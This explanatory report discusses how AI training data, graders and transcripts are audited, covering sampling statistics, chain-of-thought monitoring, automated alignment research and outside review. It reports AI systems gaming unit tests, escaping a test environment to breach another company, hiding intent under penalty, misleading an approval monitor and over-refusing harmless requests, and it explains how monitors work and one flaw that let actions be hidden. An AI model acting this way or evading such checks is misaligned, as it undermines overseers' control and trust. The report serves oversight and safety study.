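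What the developer samples also matters. In the medical run, a faulty rubric could spoil the scores of all 80 answers to its prompt, so checking the rubrics directly would be more efficient. If reviewers read the rubrics for 3,000 of the 12,519 prompts and found no faults, the developer could be 95% confident that at most ten of the rest were faulty. Answers, however, need sampling throughout the run, because a policy may start exploiting a bias late, as happened with the self-praise bonus.

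### Samples chosen by an AI reviewer

Suppose a million answers contain 1,000 defects, and an AI reviewer flags 20,000 answers, including 800 of the defective ones. People who read all the flagged answers will find 800 defects, about 40 times as many as the 20 or so they would find in 20,000 answers chosen at random.

However, people cannot learn about the 200 defects that the AI reviewer missed by reading the answers it flagged. To estimate how many it missed, they have to read a random sample of the 980,000 answers it passed. A sample of 3,000 would more likely than not contain none of the 200, and a sample of about 14,700 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sensible audit therefore covers both the flagged answers, to find defects, and a random sample of the passed answers, to estimate how many remain.

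Random sampling works less well when people and AI reviewers miss the same things. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents that do safety research, argues that the mistakes left after optimisation are mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. If this is right, a person may approve the same faulty items as an AI reviewer.

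### AI review of training transcripts

When a policy uses tools during training, the software can record a transcript of its reasoning and actions. By early 2025, OpenAI was using an AI model as a monitor to read such transcripts. In one set of tasks, the policy had to complete software so that all the unit tests passed, and it sometimes cheated by subverting the tests. OpenAI reported that the monitor was very successful at flagging these attempts, and that during training the policy had discovered two tricks that affected nearly all the training environments (the tasks and the software that runs them). According to *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on the work, a prompted GPT-4o was a much better monitor when it could read the policy's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

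OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the process. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activations at every token and pass possible problems to AI investigators. The investigators examine the reasoning, tool use and sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored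 models.

By October, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the new system raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but a September incident was a better test, because OpenAI built the system already knowing what had happened in July. In that incident, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

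These monitors mainly look for misconduct, such as the model being trained breaking into a system, rather than poor grading. They would probably miss an AI grader that rewards padded medical answers.

Developers also use AI to check data and tasks before training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a public document about a model's training and safety tests) describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data and classifiers that help exclude harmful content. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend using agents to find and repair faulty environments, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. They also recommend that people review the datasets. Repairing a faulty task before training is more useful than catching a bad answer later, because the task can reward the same trick thousands of times.

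### Why hide a policy's reasoning from its grader?

OpenAI published those guidelines on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

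Automated graders should not see the policy's step-by-step reasoning, according to a guideline reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is meant to stop the policy from learning to evade monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose a policy writes in its reasoning that it will make a failing test pass by deleting it, and then does so. If the grader reads this and lowers the score, training makes both the deletion and the admission less likely. The policy can recover the reward by deleting the test without mentioning it, and the monitor then loses its best evidence. In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising such thoughts could teach a model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave.

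The grader can still penalise the deletion itself if it sees the policy's actions, but it can't penalise cheating that shows only in the reasoning. This trade-off seems reasonable, since a monitor can read the reasoning and alert a person without affecting the reward.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some of the training of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, a safety research group, assessed OpenAI's account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to Redwood, the same mistake at Anthropic affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

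OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably hadn't done much harm. Part of its evidence was that a grader that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as those graders did with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood accepted most of the argument but pointed out that the test was too coarse to rule out a 1% effect on verdicts. It assumed that up to 1.5% of training was affected and guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The pressure on the reasoning could then have equalled that from

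0.015 × 0.01 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

of training in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. That might be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable.

OpenAI also ran experiments. All but one exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any released model had. OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood thinks that rarer properties, such as an occasional mention of a harmful goal, might change at a different speed. It put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such mentions at perhaps 3%, and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had.

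A model's reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. Redwood Research notes that training on answers alone can still change the reasoning, and that a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit its flaws.

### When AI designs the training data

AI systems can also decide what training data to make. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The method only applies to faults that researchers can already measure.

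Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and its data, and wrote a short paper explaining both. A separate Claude Opus 4.8 monitor checked the code, which was not allowed to use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The software then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent saw the scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

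A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on one. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average and six human researchers closed 20%. This comparison is a little misleading because it uses the best method from each automated run but the average human proposal. Claude's best method did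 only 20% better than the best human one.

The people also couldn't see their results and improve their ideas, while the agents submitted roughly 150 scored methods per fault. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents, and they add that the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. People would then be responsible for the standard but have little part in producing the data. An earlier Anthropic experiment led to a similar conclusion, that the main bottleneck was shifting from carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

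The agents sometimes cheated. An AI monitor scanned the transcripts behind 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Together they found 39 cases of cheating, some of which fell into more than one category. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. None of the methods that the study reported came from these cases.

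The 39 cases are only those that the AI review caught, and the reviewer was the same model as the researcher. Having people read a random sample of the other 1,562 would help show how many it missed. If they read 300 and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 15 cases remained, assuming they could recognise cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

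In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed data to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best dataset brought the model to 65% on an automated behaviour audit called Petri, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the Petri score, so this result is weaker evidence than those on unseen benchmarks. The dataset had only about 2,400 examples, which one person could read in under 100 hours at 25 an hour. Using AI to design data could therefore make complete human review practical again.

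### What does the law require?

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for data, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must use suitable practices to prepare data, including annotation and labelling, and examine the data for biases. Their datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a person to make or read the labels. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, and a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. Companies that provide general-purpose models must separately document their training data, including how they selected and filtered it, and give regulators that documentation on request.

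China's rules are more specific about checking labels. Article 8 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers that label data during development to write clear labelling rules, train the labellers, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. It doesn't specify the sample size. If a sample of 300 labels contained no errors, nearly 1% of all the labels could still be wrong, or almost 10,000 in a million. A recommended but not mandatory national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025 and covers annotation tools, rules, staff and checks in more detail.

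### What can outsiders verify?

Outsiders mostly depend on what developers tell them. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for showing reasoning to graders and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this. OpenAI later built a system to detect the mistake, scanned its past training runs and found that it had also shown reasoning to graders.

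Researchers with inside access can find more. Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found a flaw in the monitoring system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A random sample of monitored actions would not have revealed the flaw, because the sample wouldn't have included the hidden actions. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact sensitive information from the broad summary given to the public.

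In November, OpenAI agreed to longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can receive training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It can say how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

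An assessor could use the same sampling arithmetic as the developer, but only if the records are complete and the assessor chooses the sample independently. If the developer picks 3,000 clean transcripts, the assessor can't infer anything from them about the rest. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which would help if the system recorded everything.

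People without inside access can check published methods. Anthropic released the software for its automated researchers, and the main experiments used open models, so other groups can repeat those experiments. Repeating the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8 requires access to that model.

Labels are easier to check when developers publish the decisions behind them, as Lyu and Rahmani's method allows. But a model trained on 465 pairs labelled this way refused about 41% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. An outsider could have reproduced every label without learning that the model would refuse so many harmless requests.
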